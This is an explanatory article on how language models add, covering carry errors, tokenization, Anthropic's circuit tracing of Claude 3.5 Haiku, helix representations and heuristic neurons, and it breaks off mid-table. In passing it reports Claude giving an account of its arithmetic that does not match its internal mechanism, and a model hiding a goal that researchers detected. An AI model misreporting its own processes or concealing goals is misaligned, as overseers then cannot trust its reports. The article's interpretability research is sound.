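# What arithmetic errors reveal about how language models add

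## How language models add, and what a wrong answer can show

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It learns from very large amounts of text, and its developers do not program rules of arithmetic into it. Even so, a model such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT will usually answer 95 when asked for 36+59. Suppose one of them answers 85. The last digit is right and the total is ten too low, so a schoolteacher would conclude that the model failed to carry the 1.

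That diagnosis assumes that the model carries, and researchers who have looked inside language models disagree about whether they do. Some find that a model works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit separately, then combines them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes Claude handling this sum that way. Others find a collection of simple rules, each unreliable alone, and still others find a carrying procedure learned in training. More than one of these mechanisms could produce 85, so that answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. The question is whether a large number of wrong answers could.

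### Columns and carries

In school addition, pupils write the operands (the numbers being added) one above the other and work from right to left. In 36+59, the units digits 6 and 9 add up to 15, which is the raw column sum. The pupil writes 5 and carries 1 into the tens column, where the raw column sum is 3+5=8. Adding the carry gives the column sum, 9, so the answer is 95.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, put the procedure into a short formula. Let t be the raw column sum and c the carry that arrives from the right. The column sum is T = t + c. The digit to write is the remainder when T is divided by 10, and the carry to pass on is T/10, rounded down. Nothing arrives in the units column, so there c = 0. With two operands the carry never exceeds 1, because even 9+9+1 is only 19. Their own example is 147+255:

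| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operand digits | 1 and 2 | 4 and 5 | 7 and 5 |
| Raw column sum | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Column sum | 4 | 10 | 12 |
| Digit to write | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The digits in the tens column add up to 9, which is too small to produce a carry, but the carry from the units column raises the sum to 10. A column with a sum of 9 or 10 is a close carry, because its sum is either just below or just at the point where a 1 is carried to the next column.

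Adding from right to left suits people because they have already written down each carry by the time they need it. A language model normally writes its answer from left to right, so for 147+255 it must write the 4 of 402 before the 0 or the 2. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) says this mismatch makes the ordinary way of writing sums a poor format for training, because the first digit of the answer can depend on a chain of carries that starts in the last column. A model that looked no further than the tens column would get 9 from 4+5, expect no carry, and could easily begin its answer with a 3.

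A model could get most sums right by looking only one or two columns ahead for carries. Two digits can add up to anything from 0 to 18, and Baeumel and colleagues note that every total except 9 determines the outgoing carry, regardless of what arrives from the right. Ten of the hundred possible pairs of digits add up to 9, so for random operands, looking at one neighbouring column settles the carry about 90% of the time, and looking at two settles it about 99% of the time.

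The exceptions can be extreme. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) gives the example 555555555+444444448, in which the digits in every column except the last add up to 9. The answer is 1,000,000,003, but changing the final 8 to a 4 makes it 999,999,999. The leading digit, and even the length of the answer, depend on the last pair of digits.

All of this difficulty comes from the order in which the model writes the digits. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026), a study of models that can fill in the digits of an answer in different orders, explains why starting with the units is easier. When the operand digits in a column add up to 9, a written 0 shows that a carry came in from the right and passed to the next column, while a written 9 shows that there was no carry. The model can therefore work out the next digit's carry by reading only the neighbouring column. A model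 that answers in the usual order can't do this because it hasn't yet written the digits to the right.

### Tokens, forward passes and scratch work

Before a language model reads text, software splits it into units called tokens, which can be several characters long. Models differ in how their numbers are split, and Singh and Strouse (2024) surveyed the methods in use in early 2024 in *Tokenization counts*. GPT-3 had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, with no consistent pattern. PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama used one token per digit. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split long numbers into groups of three digits, starting from the left, and Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) describe the same scheme for GPT-5 in *AI-rithmetic*.

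When digits are grouped from the left, a model may have to add numbers whose groups do not line up with the groups of their sum. The operands 8302080 and 3529456 become 830|208|0 and 352|945|6, while their sum, 11831536, becomes 118|315|36. The first group of each operand covers the millions down to the ten-thousands, but the first group of the sum covers the ten-millions down to the hundred-thousands.

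Singh and Strouse could not choose the tokens because OpenAI's API (the interface through which outside programs send prompts and receive replies) accepts only text. Instead, they inserted commas to split numbers into groups from the right, as in 8,302,080. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same sums from 75.6 to 97.8 per cent. The errors without commas followed a pattern. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25 per cent of the problems right. In nearly all the others, the first three digits were correct and the fourth, where the answer's second token begins, was wrong. A wrong answer can thus reflect how the model reads and writes numbers, apart from how it adds them.

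A language model produces one token per forward pass, which is a single run of the network. Mistral-7B writes numbers one digit at a time, so it needs three passes for 402 and can use the 4 when it computes the 0. Llama 3 usually writes three digits as one token, so it must compute every carry in 147+255 in a single pass. The two models would therefore produce the same wrong answer, 302, under rather different conditions.

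A model that answers at once differs even more from one that writes out intermediate steps first. A reasoning model writes these steps, sometimes in text that the user never sees, and can use them to do column addition from the right, as a pupil does. A model with a calculator or a programming tool can send the sum to the tool and copy the result. So an 85 from a model that answered at once reflects the arithmetic inside a few forward passes. An 85 from a reasoning model may come from a mistake in any of a dozen written steps, and an 85 from a model that has a calculator probably has nothing to do with addition.

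Bie and colleagues at Google gave a set of models from 2024 and 2025 a hundred random sums at each length from one digit to a hundred, and told them to write just the answer. As the numbers grew longer, accuracy fell well below 100 per cent for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version usually computed the sum with a short Python script. It still made some mistakes, because it either failed to use the tool or miscopied the tool's output.

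An instruction to write just the answer also applies only to the visible reply. A reasoning model can still work through the sum in hidden text, so its errors are hard to compare with a claim about what happens in one forward pass.

### What one wrong answer is worth

An error favours one mechanism over another only to the extent that the first made it more probable. Take two imaginary mechanisms, A and B, with invented numbers. Faced with 36+59, A answers 85 in six attempts out of a hundred and B in two:

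Probability of 85: 0.06 under A, 0.02 under B  
Likelihood ratio: 0.06 / 0.02 = 3

Someone who thought A and B equally plausible should now favour A by three to one, but someone who thought B ten times as plausible should still favour B, by ten to three. If both mechanisms gave 85 twice in a hundred attempts, the ratio would be 1 and the error would not help to choose between them, however well it fitted A. The schoolteacher's diagnosis, "forgot to carry the 1", describes 85 perfectly, but another explanation might too, so the fit alone is not evidence for the diagnosis.

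When errors are independent, their ratios multiply, so five errors that each favour A by three to one together favour it by 243 to one. But independence is a strong assumption. If all five errors arise because the tokens of a long number failed to line up, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

A mechanism's error signature is the size and position of the errors it would produce, and the conditions under which they would occur. In our example, the answer is off by ten, the error is in the tens digit, and the units column produces a carry. We can test whether the carry matters by comparing 36+59 with 34+61, which also equals 95 but involves no carry. A mechanism that occasionally loses a carry should sometimes answer 85 to 36+59, but losing carries would not make it answer 85 to 34+61. If a model gives 85 equally often for both, lost carries are a poor explanation.

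Long, unusual errors are stronger evidence than short ones because they are less likely to match a pattern by chance. Bie and colleagues looked for misalignment errors, which are answers that match the sum after one operand is shifted by one or more places. For example, shifting the first number in 555555+123456 gives 5555550+123456, which equals 5,679,006. They counted an answer only if at least its first six digits matched a sum with a shift of up to ten places in either direction. At most twenty of roughly a million possible beginnings would match, so a random answer would pass about 0.002 per cent of the time. This rules out luck but doesn't show which of several non-random processes caused the shift.

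A single wrong digit leaves much more room for interpretation, and it is easy to assume what is in dispute. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) works backwards from a model's output to the carry it must have used. If the model got the raw column sum right, a digit that is one too low means the carry was one too small, and a digit that is one too high means the carry was one too large. In the answer 85, the raw sum of the tens column is 8 and the model wrote 8, so by this reasoning it used a carry of 0 where it needed 1. The reasoning is sound, but it depends on the model having got the raw sum right. A model that took 3+5 to be 7 and then correctly added the carry would also have written 8.

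### A precedent in children's mistakes

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton's 1978 paper on "procedural bugs" applied this kind of inference to schoolchildren. It proposed that many wrong answers in arithmetic come from a pupil faithfully following a faulty procedure. One such bug in subtraction is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, so that 143−28 gives 125. Schoenfeld (1982), in *Recent Advances in Mathematics Education*, summarises their test of the idea on 1,325 students, each of whom did 15 subtractions. On more than 20 per cent of the answer sheets, every answer matched one of the hypothesised bugs, and another 20 per cent came close. Ordinary marking would have given 60 per cent to the 107 students who missed all six problems that required borrowing from a zero.

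An addition example in an earlier report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), shows the method most clearly. A student answers 1345 to 328+917 and 1141 to 989+52. Both answers are exactly 100 too high. The proposed bug is that the student never clears the carry after using it, and so keeps adding it to every column further left. This hypothesis is then tested on new problems. It predicts 1361 for 446+815 and 700 for 201+399, where the right answers are 1261 and 600. Schoenfeld compares this to debugging a program without its listing. You can never be certain that you have found the right bug, but you can predict the next mistakes and check whether they occur.

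In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) attributed a bug to a student only if it generated the student's answers to an entire test. The bug had to predict which problems the student would get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer. Errors that fell short of this standard might be slips. Few claims about language models meet it, although Singh and Strouse openly borrow the reasoning. They cite the way cognitive scientists treat stereotyped errors, and take the regular failure at the fourth digit as a sign of some underlying algorithm.

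*The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that computer programs that diagnosed subtraction errors in this way failed with about half of the children. One reason, which Orey had already raised in *Error Patterns* (1987), is that children learn while they work, so a pupil who changes method halfway through a test looks inconsistent. Another reason is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to infer a mechanism from its mistakes. VanLehn, quoted on the web page *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, observed that students drift from one bug to another while the underlying procedure stays the same. When students reach a gap in the procedure, they improvise, and different improvisations look like different bugs.

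Orey's problem is milder for language models, because a fixed model does not learn from one prompt to the next and can be tested on thousands of sums. VanLehn's problem still applies in full, because a single stable mechanism could produce errors of many different kinds.

### Closed models

For many models, researchers don't have to rely on mistakes alone. The developers of Mistral-7B and Llama 3 have released the networks, so researchers can record their internal activity and deliberately change it to see how the output responds. These changes are called interventions. A closed model such as Claude or GPT-5 runs on its developer's computers, so only the developer can examine its internal activity, while everyone else is limited to sending prompts and reading the replies.

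Anthropic's published account of how a model adds 36+59 concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat the inspection. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute, because when someone asked Claude how it had arrived at 95, it described the standard method of carrying the 1, which is not what Anthropic's researchers had found inside it. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. Anthropic also says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools.

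An independent check would therefore be useful, and not only for studying addition. Anthropic hopes that looking inside models will eventually reveal whether they share human values, and reports an experiment in which its researchers found traces of a hidden goal that a model tended not to disclose. If developers start to base safety claims on such evidence, regulators and independent researchers will want a way to test those claims from the outside. Addition is a convenient way to find out how far such testing can go, because the right answer is always known and new problems are easy to generate.

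A closed model can change while keeping the same name. Singh and Strouse found that tokenization had a large effect on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and a weaker one on the June version, but they had no way of knowing what OpenAI had changed in between. Wrong answers collected from one version are therefore evidence about that version, and a developer's claim about internals applies to the particular model its researchers examined.

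## The view that approximate size and last digit are computed in parallel

Anthropic's account of 36+59 concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model the company released in October 2024. Its researchers published their findings in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) presents the method and applies it to how Haiku adds. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to many other behaviours and examines where else the parts used for addition appear. In the circuit they describe, a magnitude pathway computes the approximate total, a last-digit pathway computes the exact final digit, and the two combine late in the forward pass.

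### A readable stand-in for the model

Haiku is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, for example from the 36 and the 59 to the equals sign. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then processes the information at each token with many artificial neurons. Researchers can record what every neuron does, but the recordings are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things.

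Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate the MLPs. Its units are called features, and the training penalises the network for using many of them at once. The largest version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Because so few are active, a feature often responds to something a person can name, such as a number ending in 6. Replacing the MLP neurons with these features produces what the researchers call a replacement model.

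The replacement model only approximates the original. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the attention patterns (the record of which tokens drew information from which) from the original model and hold them fixed. They also add an error term wherever the features don't fully reproduce the original's computation. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

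These corrections also make the calculations inside the replacement simple. With attention fixed, each feature contributes its activity times a constant weight to a later feature, whose total input is the sum of all such contributions. The researchers can therefore trace the answer back through the features that contributed to it, until they reach the prompt. The resulting map is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features, prompt tokens, error terms and possible outputs, and its arrows show how much one node contributed to another.

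Even a short prompt can yield millions of arrows. A pruning program removes the weak ones, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent. The researchers then sort the remaining features into groups by hand and label each group. The result is a hypothesis, because the replacement model could reach the same answer as Haiku in a different way. To test it, they intervene in Haiku itself on the features identified in the graph.

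### What each feature responds to

Labelling a feature normally means reading passages of text in which it is active and guessing what they have in common. Addition offers something better, because the researchers can try every case. They gave the model all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b running from 0 to 99, and recorded each feature's activity on the equals sign. (The prefix "calc:" helps the 18-layer model. Haiku doesn't need it, but the researchers kept it so that they could compare the two.)

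An operand plot shows one feature's activity on a square grid, with the first operand along one side and the second along the other. Each of the 10,000 cells stands for one sum, and its colour shows how active the feature was. The shape of the coloured region shows what the feature detects. If a feature depends only on whether one operand is near 57, the plot has a single stripe. If it depends on whether that operand ends in 9, the plot has ten thin, evenly spaced stripes. A feature for totals near 92 gives a diagonal band, because sums with the same total lie along a diagonal. A feature for totals ending in 5 gives a set of parallel diagonals.

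One important feature appears as a grid of isolated dots. It is active when one operand ends in 6 and the other ends in 9. The researchers write it as _6 + _9, where the underscore can be any digit. An ideal version would be active in 200 of the 10,000 cells, counting both orders, while an ideal feature for sums ending in 5 would be active in 1,000.

The two are easy to confuse without operand plots. When Ameisen and colleagues had only passages of text, they mistook a _6 + _9 feature for one that detects sums ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. They also struggled to distinguish features that measure size at different levels of precision. They point out that labels are probably much less reliable for vaguer subjects, where nobody can draw an operand plot.

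An operand plot describes a feature completely for two-digit sums, but it doesn't show how the feature behaves when the operands have three or more digits.

### From 36+59 to 95

In the attribution graph for 36+59, information from the operands splits up almost at once. Some features register an operand's approximate size and others its last digit. (A few respond to the exact number.) Lindsey and colleagues trace the two main routes through the following stages:

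| Stage | Magnitude pathway | Last-digit pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an operand | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Looking up the pair | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Describing the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

The labels on the left are approximate, so a feature for totals near 92 can contribute to a sum of 95. The graph also has a third pathway of intermediate precision, so "two pathways" is a simplification.

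The features in the middle row are lookup features, which work like entries in the addition table that children memorise. One such entry is that a 6 and a 9 give a last digit of 5. Each feature raises the scores of many possible answers rather than representing the whole answer. The magnitude pathway raises the scores of numbers around 92, and the last-digit pathway raises those of numbers ending in 5. The only number ending in 5 that is close to 92 is 95, so both pathways raise its score and the model outputs it.

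A pupil needs the carried 1 to know that the answer is in the nineties and not the eighties. On this account, the model doesn't use a carry, because its rough total is already in the low nineties without working out whether 6+9 exceeds 9.

Ameisen and colleagues also examined the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt and so aren't specific to this one sum. Features that promote a number ending in 5 receive input from features for 6 + 9, 7 + 8 and so on, as the account requires. Almost no features represent the full solution until the very last layers. The researchers conclude that the model uses several partial rules at once rather than a single step-by-step program, which is close to the view that addition is a collection of heuristics.

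### Why there has to be a lookup step

Ameisen and colleagues show that a feature of the kind they study cannot read the two operands and respond directly to their sum. The model therefore has to detect the pair 6 and 9 first and the final 5 afterwards, though the extra step may seem wasteful.

A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total exceeds a threshold. Let L(a) be the input it receives from the left operand and R(b) the input from the right operand, with the threshold subtracted in advance, so that the feature is active whenever L(a) + R(b) is above zero. Suppose it is meant to detect sums equal to 5. It must be active for 1+4 and for 2+3:

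L(1) + R(4) > 0  
L(2) + R(3) > 0

Adding the two lines and regrouping the terms gives:

[L(1) + R(3)] + [L(2) + R(4)] > 0

If two quantities have a positive sum, at least one of them is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4, which make 4 and 6. It therefore can't respond to every pair that sums to 5 and to no other pair. The researchers call this the parallelogram constraint. It means that no feature that reads the operands in one step can be a general feature for a sum.

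A lookup feature avoids this problem. For example, 36+59 and 16+29 should both activate _6 + _9. Exchanging their second operands gives 36+29 and 16+59, whose operands also end in 6 and 9, so any extra activity the constraint requires is correct. Five pairs of digits give a final 5 (0 and 5, 1 and 4, 2 and 3, 6 and 9, 7 and 8). A later feature can detect sums ending in 5 by being active whenever the lookup feature for any of these pairs is active.

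The proof depends on the two inputs being added before the threshold applies. That holds for the features in the replacement model and, according to Ameisen and colleagues, for the neurons of the models they studied. Some other models, including the Llama 3 family, have neurons that multiply two such totals, so the proof doesn't cover them as it stands.

### Changing the circuit

To test the graph, the researchers intervened on one group of features at a time while Haiku processed 36+59. They set the group's activity to the negative of its normal value rather than to zero, because the features capture only part of the model's mechanism and milder changes often have little effect.

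Suppressing the features for an operand ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit pathway, including the lookup features and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the magnitude pathway mostly intact. Haiku then answered 98 with confidence. The tens digit was still 9, and the 8 is the last digit of 9+9, as if the model had added the other operand's last digit to itself.

That explanation fails the mirror-image test. Suppressing the features for an operand ending in 9 should leave two sixes, which sum to 12, so the answer should be 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise readers to treat such numerology with skepticism. An arbitrary last digit would match the explanation about one time in ten, so one match in two attempts is weak evidence for it. Both answers do support the broader claim that the routes are separate, since the last digit changed each time and the tens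 digit did not.

In the reverse intervention, suppressing the features for the operands' rough sizes weakened the magnitude pathway and left the last-digit pathway unchanged.

Suppressing the _6 + _9 lookup features instead spread the model's answer over a range of about five numbers. This is roughly what should happen if the model still has the approximate total but has lost the last digit, and it gives some idea of how precise the magnitude pathway is. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if a range of five contains the right number, the last digit is enough to identify it. Suppressing a later group of features, for sums ending in 95, spread the answer over a wider range.

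Some of the agreement between these tests and the graph is automatic because the researchers also held attention fixed during the interventions. Under those conditions, changing one feature is almost bound to have the predicted direct effect on the next. The informative results are further down the chain, especially the change in the model's answer, which Lindsey and colleagues regard as the most important check.

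They also report a better-controlled version of the 98 result, from text that doesn't look like arithmetic. The _6 + _9 feature is active in lists of academic references when the model is about to predict a year. One reference is to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the model can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the _6 + _9 features with _9 + _9 features, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit matches the addition-table entry they put in, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, and explaining it doesn't require assuming that the model used a number twice.

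The same feature was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where each period lasted 38 or 39 minutes and the current one had begun at minute 6. It was active just where the model had to predict the end of the period, at minute 45. The lookup features therefore aren't tied to prompts with a plus sign. They also don't always lead the model to output their result. In the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 favour an answer of 9 by default, but other features respond to the multiplication that follows, and the model answers 27.

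### How much of Haiku the account covers

Because attention patterns are held fixed, an attribution graph shows what information moved from one token to another but can't explain why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" appeared earlier, not why the model attended to it. For 36+59 the loss is probably small, because the equals sign has just two numbers to draw on. With long numbers that take up several tokens, however, the model must match up the right groups of digits, presumably through attention. If the misalignment errors that Bie and colleagues counted arise there, this method would not explain them.

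The features are also incomplete. In the largest set of features for Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent, so by that measure about a fifth of what the MLPs produce is missing. When the researchers disturbed the corrected replacement and the original in the same way, the responses were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged over the following layers. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that the published cases are the successes.

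The main obstacle to testing the account through wrong answers is the range of sums studied. The operand plots all cover numbers from 0 to 99, and Haiku answers all 10,000 of those prompts correctly. There are therefore no errors to examine on the sums where researchers have traced the circuit. A model might make errors on longer sums, but nobody has shown that it uses the same circuit for them. The 18-layer research model is 98.6 per cent accurate. Its features belong to the same families as Haiku's but are less precise, which Ameisen and colleagues suggest may explain its errors.

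### Numbers on a helix

A month before Anthropic's papers came out, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) described a similar split in the computation in three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their paper, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, covers the same range of sums, from 0+0 to 99+99. They began with how the models represent a single number, rather than looking for features and tracing their connections.

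They fed GPT-J the numbers from 0 to 360 and recorded its internal activity after the first layer. A Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern down into regular waves, showed strong waves that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. A period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and a period of 10 tracks the last digit. The activity also contained a component that rose steadily with the size of the number. Combining a steady rise with a rotation gives a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and the researchers proposed that the model stores each number a as a point on a generalised helix with several rotations at once:

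B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

This is a list of nine quantities, one for the steady rise and two for each period T. A fixed matrix, fitted to the data, converts the list into the model's internal coordinates. The researchers chose the periods partly by judgement. The wave with period 2 shows up in an analysis of 360 numbers but not in one of 361, and they included 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10.

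The researchers then tested whether GPT-J uses the helix, since a good fit alone doesn't prove that it does. They gave the model a sum with the wrong first operand, replaced its activity on that operand with the helix for the right one, and measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. Inserting the model's own recorded activity raised the score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

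To add two numbers in this form, a model can turn dials. Each period is a clock face, each operand is an angle, and the answer is the sum of the angles. For 36+59 the dials read as follows:

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
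| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

On the dial with period 10, a total of 15 wraps around to 5, as it does in the units column, but no dial passes anything on to another. This procedure is called the Clock algorithm. Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed it in 2023 for a tiny network trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock.

The dial with period 100 would be enough for any answer below 100 if the model could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a little noise would turn 95 into 94 or 96. They are 36 degrees apart on the dial with period 10 and 180 degrees apart on the dial with period 2, so these dials make the reading more precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested an alternative, adding along a straight line. The line they fitted to GPT-J's number representations had an R² of 0.997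 (1 would be perfect), but adding positions on it gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time for sums below 100. GPT-J itself is right more than 80 per cent of the time on those sums.

In GPT-J, attention in roughly layers 9 to 14 moves the two operands' helices to the last token. The MLPs in roughly layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

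Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the models turn helices for a and b into a helix for a+b, but not how. To add two angles, a model that stores sines and cosines has to multiply them, as in the identity cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do something like this but could not isolate it. The evidence was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. They think Llama likely uses a modified algorithm, perhaps because of its multiplying neurons. Models such as Gemma 2, which read numbers one digit at a time, must need additional steps to put the digits together.

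### Whether the two accounts describe one mechanism

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic treat their account and Kantamneni and Tegmark's as complementary. Kantamneni and Tegmark start from how a model represents numbers, while Ameisen and colleagues start from the steps of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues interpret the features in Haiku as essentially high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method, calculated separately, with results that coincide only at the right answer. A slow rotation gives approximate size and a fast one gives the last digit, so "near 92" and "ends in 5" can be rough names for positions on the two rotations. Some of the important features in Haiku have operand plots that resemble those of individual neurons in GPT-J.

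The match isn't complete, though. Haiku has features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9 or 95, which the helix doesn't naturally represent. (Numbers starting with 95 include both 95 and 950 to 959.) But Ameisen and colleagues concede that some of their less important features, which are roughly periodic and hard to interpret, may be artefacts of their method splitting up a periodic representation. Nobody has fitted the helix to Haiku and checked by intervention whether the lookup features act on it, so the idea that both descriptions apply to the same mechanism is still a conjecture.

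Later work suggests that the periodic representation is very common. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight open models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 dominant frequencies in their representations of numbers, but not of other tokens. The researchers also trained probes, which are simple programs that estimate a value from a model's internal activity. Probes built around sine waves recovered the right number more than 90 per cent of the time in most of the layers and models tested, including from ordinary prose about medicine or cooking. The researchers report that making the waves in a model more regular can reduce its arithmetic errors.

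This makes it plausible that a closed model also stores numbers as waves. It is weaker evidence about how such a model adds, because a model can hold information in a certain shape without using that shape to calculate. A study of calendar questions gives a clear example.

### The geometric calculator

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 to February. Language models also represent the months as points on a circle, and moving halfway round it would give the same answer. That circle is present when Llama reads the word "August", but it plays no detectable part in the addition. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the research took place, describes the adding machinery as a general-purpose module in its plain-language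 account, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

The main evidence comes from moving internal activity between prompts. The researchers took the activity at layer 18 for "six months after August", inserted it into an unrelated addition prompt, and found that the model tended to print 14. Across many such pairs, it printed the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, if one counts 114 as 14, and it never printed a month. In the reverse direction, inserting activity from 6+8 into a question about months led the model to answer February.

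Feucht and colleagues traced the module to 28 neurons at layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Setting those 28 to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent. When the researchers kept them and set all the others in the layer's MLP to zero, accuracy was still 86 per cent. This smaller drop came mostly from sums with two large operands, so the researchers probably missed some neurons that deal with size.

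The 28 neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each cluster computes the sum modulo its period. Each neuron in a cluster contributes a vector, and the direction of the vectors' total gives the cluster's answer. Two of the neurons represent only whether the sum is odd or even. Setting just those two to zero shifted the model's probability from the right answer to the numbers immediately above and below it, as one would expect if the short-period clusters refine an approximate total.

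This partly fills the gap that Kantamneni and Tegmark left, since it identifies neurons that take in two operands and produce the periodic components of their sum. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons read a different operand through each of their two inputs, then multiply the two. So Llama can combine its operands by multiplication, whereas the features in Haiku's replacement model can only add and compare with a threshold. The two models may well share a parallel strategy but carry it out differently.

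The researchers also set the dials themselves. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they set the dials to 6 and checked whether the model answered June instead of July. For most targets, the answer changed to the intended month, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times their natural size. Because this scaling was needed, Goodfire calls the explanation compelling but incomplete. Feucht and colleagues also caution that their findings may not extend beyond Llama-3.1-8B.

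A model can also get a calendar question wrong after adding correctly. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B names the right month every time when the sum is 12 or less, but does badly when the sum runs past the end of the year. Over all sums up to 96, it is right only 36.3 per cent of the time. When Feucht and colleagues took the internal activity from questions that the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, and inserted it into addition prompts, the model gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. It had often found the right sum, such as 20 + 10 = 30, but failed to convert it to the right month, June.

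## The view that addition is a collection of heuristics

The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B appear to be parts of a single mechanism. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied close relatives of that model and described a less orderly process. In their view, the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised sums. This bag is a large collection of simple rules, each of which raises the scores of answers with some property. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them each raise the right answer's score a little.

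### Finding the neurons that write the answer

The study covers four open models, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had two operands with an operator between them, followed by an equals sign, and included no worked examples. The operands ran from 0 to 300. The answer had to fit into one token, so the models had to produce it in a single forward pass, and it could not exceed 1,000 for the Llama models or 520 for the other two. Both Llama models got 97 per cent of the additions right, Pythia 30 per cent and GPT-J 23 per cent.

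To find the components that matter, Nikankin and colleagues worked with pairs of prompts such as 226−68 and 21+17. They recorded the model's activity on the second prompt, then copied one component's activity into the model while it processed the first. If the component matters, the right answer r (158) should become less probable and the other prompt's answer r′ (38) more probable. With P for a probability before the change and P* for the same probability afterwards, they measured:

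Effect = ½ × [(P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r)]

As a made-up example, suppose the copy lowers the probability of 158 from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises the probability of 38 from 0.01 to 0.03. The first fraction is 2 and the second is 1, so the effect is 1.5.

Attention consists of many separate units called heads, and very few had a large effect. Six are enough for addition in Llama3-8B. Three of these are used in all four arithmetic operations, and each copies information from a single token (the first operand, the operator or the second operand) to the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer, which probes could read reliably only at the equals sign and only from layer 16 onwards.

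The researchers repeated the copying with single neurons and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough. They checked this by holding the less important neurons at their average activity and measuring how much of the right answer's score remained. On their scale, 1 stands for the whole model and 0 for a model with every component held at its average. The addition circuit with complete MLPs reached 0.97, and the value stayed high when they kept only 200 neurons in each of the later MLPs. A value of 0.97 doesn't mean 97 per cent accuracy, because the scale compares the right answer's score with the highest score, and a wrong answer can still score slightly higher than the right one.

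### What the neurons respond to

That left 3,200 neurons for addition in Llama3-8B, 200 in each of 16 layers. For each one, Nikankin and colleagues charted its activity over all pairs of operands, much as Anthropic did with its operand plots. They also read off which numbers the neuron's output promotes. Most of the patterns they recognised belong to five types:

| Type | When the neuron is active | Example from Llama3-8B |
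|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in some interval | The sum is between 240 and 270 |
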